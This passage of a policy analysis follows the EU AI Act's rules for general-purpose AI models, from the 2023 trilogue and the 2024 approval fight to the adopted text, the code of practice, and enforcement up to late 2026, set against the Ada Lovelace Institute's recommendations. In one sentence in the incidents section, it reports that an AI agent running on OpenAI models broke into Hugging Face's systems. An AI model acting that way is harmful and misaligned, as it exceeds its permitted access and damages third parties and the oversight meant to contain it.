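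The text that the presidency sent to the member states' ambassadors the next day nevertheless went further by imposing obligations, which the presidency described as "very limited" in Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). All providers would have to evaluate their models, write technical documentation, inform downstream companies and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. A model would enter this upper tier if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The presidency had dropped the audit duty that was in the early November draft, which was probably its most damaging concession that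 month from the Institute's point of view.

The ambassadors gave the presidency revised mandates on 29 November and 1 December. By then the Council's position contained binding duties and two tiers, so France, Germany and Italy had lost much of the argument among the member states before the final trilogue began.

That session opened at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December. Negotiators settled the rules for models within the first 22 hours and agreed on the whole law shortly before midnight on Friday 8 December. Agence Europe concluded that the Parliament's approach to models seemed to have prevailed. The duties stayed in the law, and codes became a way to comply with them. According to the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), the threshold for the upper tier came down to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Council's figure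 but still higher than the Parliament had first wanted. The three governments got something like their penalty-free start, because the Commission could not fine model providers during the first year the rules applied.

### Why approval was still uncertain in January 2024

The December deal was provisional until the member states and the Parliament approved it. A French official said the government wanted to reopen the trilogue talks, according to a Politico report that Pinsent Masons cited. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, described in *Council to vote on EU AI Act* how France and Germany tried to assemble a blocking minority, which requires at least four member states with more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy had enough people between them but needed a fourth country, and Austria also had reservations, mainly about data protection. Some German representatives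 said they objected because the Act did not ban biometric surveillance. EDRi doubted this, because Germany had not fought for such a ban and leaked documents suggested a dislike of the rules for general-purpose models.

On 30 January 2024, three days before the ambassadors were due to vote, Birtwistle urged governments and the Parliament to approve the text, calling it "a workable, pragmatic compromise" and "the first serious attempt to mitigate the risks of general purpose AI models" (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024). Birtwistle answered the innovation argument by saying that regulation often helps innovation and competition, and that European businesses would benefit from proper assurance about the technology they build on. Birtwistle warned that blocking the Act or delaying it until 2025 or later would take the EU "back to square one" and let the biggest companies speed up development without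 safeguards.

The statement acknowledged "potentially flawed elements" but did not name them, and it left out the third-party checks and staged release that the Institute had wanted in the autumn. This was sensible at the time because the governments pressing to reopen the text wanted lighter rules for models, so new talks were more likely to remove duties than add them. European elections in June also left little time to negotiate again.

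Wissing announced Germany's support on the same day. France was the last to drop its opposition, and did so after securing conditions, Foo reported for Reuters. The ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text on 2 February, two committees of the Parliament approved it on 13 February, and the full Parliament did so on 13 March.

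## How do the adopted rules compare with the Institute's recommendations?

The AI Act became law in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It gives every provider of general-purpose AI models binding duties, as the Institute had wanted, but it lets providers test their own models, which the Institute had argued against. On the whole, the demands the Institute endorsed from the Parliament's text fared better than those it added.

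### Two tiers of providers

The text that the European Parliament and the Council adopted deals with GPAI models in its fifth chapter. Four duties apply to all providers, as the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties;
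- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

The upper tier consists of GPAI models with systemic risk. Article 51 places a model there if it has high-impact capabilities, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold on other criteria, such as its number of business users.

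Article 55 requires providers in the upper tier to evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect their models against cyberattacks. Few companies have these duties. In March 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 25 models were in the upper tier.

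Articles 88 to 94 give the Commission, acting through the AI Office, sole power to supervise model providers. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Under Article 101 it can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

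### The recommendations one by one

| The Institute's recommendation | Origin | What the Act does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply all of Article 28b to every provider | Parliament | Sets documentation and copyright duties for all, and risk duties for the upper tier only | Partly adopted |
| Cover open-source models | Parliament | Lifts two of the four basic duties for open models below the upper tier | Partly adopted |
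| Reject the Article 4c disclaimer | Parliament | Has no such exemption for models, but keeps a smaller one for systems | Largely adopted |
| Create a central AI Office | Parliament | Gives the role to an office inside the Commission | Adopted |
| Fund the AI Office partly through fees on large developers | Institute | Relies on the EU budget | Not adopted |
| Require notice when a large training run starts | Institute | Requires notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing that the model will reach it | Partly adopted |
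| Require third-party conformity assessment | Institute | Lets providers evaluate their own models | Not adopted |
| Require structured access and staged release | Institute | Lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model | Not adopted |
| Make API providers take complaints, correct problems and notify authorities | Institute | Requires incident reports from the upper tier, but no complaint channel for users | Partly adopted |
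| Name the underlying model in every product | Institute | Has no such duty | Not adopted |
| Give vetted researchers access and legal protection | Institute | Has no such right | Not adopted |
| Set up an EU Benchmarking Institute | Institute, after a Parliament committee | Creates no such body | Not adopted |
| Allow extra duties for important models and exemptions for public benefit | Institute | Creates the upper tier, but no public-benefit exemption | Partly adopted |

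The adopted Act dropped or narrowed several requirements in the Parliament's Article 28b. It requires risk reduction only for models in the upper tier and has no separate quality management or registration duty for models. The Parliament wanted providers to reduce energy use, but the Act instead makes it an item in the technical documentation.

Six of the Institute's nine additions failed outright, but none of its four endorsements did. This is probably because the Parliament's negotiators had a mandate for the endorsed demands and could bargain with them, while no negotiator had to defend the additions. The Institute's other endorsements fared similarly. The Act uses the word "deployer", gives people a right to complain about AI systems, and requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, all of which the Parliament had proposed.

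### Codes inside a binding law

France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes instead of legal duties. Under Article 56, the AI Office helps to draw up codes of practice, and a provider can follow one to show that it meets Articles 53 and 55. A provider that doesn't follow a code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The duties and fines come from the Act whether or not a provider follows a code.

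The Commission published the first code on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* stresses that the code is voluntary and creates no new legal obligations. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and, despite its earlier lobbying, Mistral among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

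In March 2025, the Institute's director, Gaia Marcus, commented that the code's third draft largely drew on what companies already did or had promised to do. Marcus thought it would therefore be, for now, more "a useful compliance tool for companies" than a way of raising standards. The joint non-paper had also based its model cards on existing best practice, but unlike that proposal, the adopted law is backed by penalties.

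In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law meant to simplify compliance. It ended the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies. The Commission must instead publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

### Who tests the models

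The Institute wanted a notified body to check every model, but Article 55 requires evaluation only in the upper tier and leaves it to the provider. The Act's recitals mention both internal and independent external testing as options.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* goes further. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, unless they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied with the code or that they could not find a suitably qualified evaluator. Slaughter and May's *AI Act’s new GPAI Code out finally* reported that industry bodies had called external risk assessments burdensome when the third draft appeared. DLA Piper (2025) noted that the requirement remained despite discussions about removing it and that it applies in most cases.

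This is the closest the Institute came to getting its main demand, but it still falls short. The signatory chooses the evaluator, whose findings feed into the company's own risk assessment. A notified body could have kept the model off the market by refusing a certificate. Meta, which has not signed, must satisfy the Commission that its methods are adequate but has not committed to any outside testing.

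The exemption for missing evaluators deals with the shortage of auditors by letting a release go ahead with internal testing. There is also still a shortage of agreed standards. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on what qualifications and independence these evaluators need.

Marcus welcomed changes in the third draft that made it harder for providers to exclude themselves from external assessment, calling such assessment "a critical mechanism to ensure meaningful scrutiny", but complained that the drafters had considerably weakened the safeguards since the first draft, narrowed the range of risks and apparently reduced protection for whistleblowers. No comparable statement by the Institute on the omnibus or on enforcement is easy to find.

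The code also contains a version of the Institute's safe harbour. Signatories promise to give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release, and not to retaliate against them for testing within set limits. But each company decides which applicants to admit, whereas the Institute had wanted the law to require access.

### Notice of training

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the condition for the upper tier, or once "it becomes known that it will be met". Companies plan their computing power before a large training run, so a provider will often know early. The Commission tells providers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Notice for the largest models could therefore come at or before the start of training, which is about what the Institute asked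 for.

However, the notification only has to show that the model meets the condition, while the Institute also wanted capability evaluations and early access for regulators and vetted researchers. A provider can argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Training runs below the threshold need no notification.

### Open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts open-source providers from the first two basic duties, technical documentation and information for downstream companies. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open licence and publish its parameters, its architecture and information on its use. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

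The Institute wanted the AI Office to grant exemptions case by case to models of public benefit. The Act instead grants them automatically to anyone who meets the conditions, so volunteer projects do not have to wait for a decision. Its recitals exclude models that a company sells or otherwise monetises from the exemption, which addresses part of the Institute's objection to open release as a business strategy.

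But the exemption is wider in one respect than the open-source coalition requested in 2023, because the coalition accepted documentation for every model on the market. A small company that builds on a free model below the threshold may therefore be legally entitled to less information than the open-source community had been willing to provide.

### Incidents and complaints

The Institute asked the AI Office to publish information about serious incidents, including near misses, and to let whistleblowers and affected people report them. The Act requires upper-tier providers to report serious incidents but does not require anyone to publish those reports.

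The importance of publication became clear in July 2026, when an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act. Both accounts can be true, because a provider must report to the authorities, not to members of the Parliament or the public.

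The Commission has opened three channels for complaints. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that companies that build on a model can complain that its provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. The Commission promises confidentiality, but the companies must give their names, which may deter a start-up that depends on the provider's API. The public can complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, and people who work with providers can use a whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Job applicants who suspect that an underlying model contributed to their rejection have no dedicated channel for that complaint.

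### What remains of the disclaimer

Article 25 covers companies that turn an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. If a supplier repurposes a general chatbot to sift job applications for an employer, the supplier becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's original provider must help the supplier comply. The omnibus specified that this help includes documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing.

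The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly stated that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 25*. This exemption is weaker than Article 4c because it removes a duty to help other companies, rather than the requirements on the provider's own technology. The exemption also applies to systems, so a model provider cannot use it to avoid Articles 53 and 55.

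The new exclusion is less strict in one way, because it requires only a clear statement and drops Article 4c's conditions on good faith and expected misuse.

Article 25(4) requires a company that supplies a model as a component of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's maker on the information, technical access and help the maker needs. The rule covers open-source GPAI models too. A model provider can still forbid high-risk uses in its terms and decline to sign.

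### One hiring tool under four sets of rules

Suppose a start-up uses a language model through an API to rank job applicants, and the model rates women lower because of its training data.

Under the Council's 2022 text, the model's provider could have avoided further duties by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it met Article 4c's conditions. Without that exclusion, it would still have had no specific duties until the Commission adopted an implementing act. The start-up would have had all the duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

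The joint non-paper would have left the start-up with the same duties. The model's provider would have published a model card, perhaps with the results of bias studies. If the card was poor, the start-up could have reported this to the new governance body, but the provider would have faced no penalty at first.

Under the Institute's plan, checks would have begun with the provider, which would have notified a regulator of the training run, passed a notified body's assessment and released the model in stages. Auditors with access to the data could have looked for the bias at its source. The start-up would still have tested its own tool and met the high-risk duties, but it would also have had to tell employers and applicants which model it used.

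Under the adopted Act, the provider must tell the start-up about the model's capabilities and limitations. It must also document any methods it used to detect bias in the data, but it gives that document to the authorities, on request. If the model is in the upper tier, the provider must also reduce systemic risks. The code requires signatories to always assess four of these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among the four, though signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A provider could therefore follow the code closely without ever testing whether its model marks down women's job applications. The Institute based its case for regulating providers on this kind of inherited flaw.

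The start-up's own duties have not begun. The omnibus moved them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and the other uses on the high-risk list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts. The stated reasons were late standards and slow national authorities. The delay also covers Article 25, so the provider does not yet have to sign a written agreement with the start-up. In 2023 the Institute feared that downstream companies would carry the duties instead of model providers, but for now the duties fall mostly on model providers.

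A tool already on the market in December 2027 can stay there without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned that some sensitive systems could escape them permanently. Even a new tool will not need an outside check, because biometric systems are the only ones on the high-risk list that can require a notified body. The start-up will assess its own compliance, as the provider of the model it uses did.

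### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's first tool of choice. The formal powers are for cases where these dialogues are not enough.

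The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of such models, took the requests as a sign, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, that the Office expected companies to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. It is unclear from public accounts whether the Office asked about external evaluators or monitoring after release. Knowing this would show how much the code's promise of outside testing means in practice.

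*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These questions are closer to the supervision the Institute wanted, since they concern what happened with particular companies' models. But they came after the incidents, and the Institute had wanted regulators to learn of problems before full release.

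How far the Office can go depends partly on its staff. A Commission official told Soares in July that the Office had 145 people, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, wanted the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people on GPAI supervision alone by 2030. That would still be far fewer people than work at Britain's aviation regulator, which the Institute had used as a benchmark.
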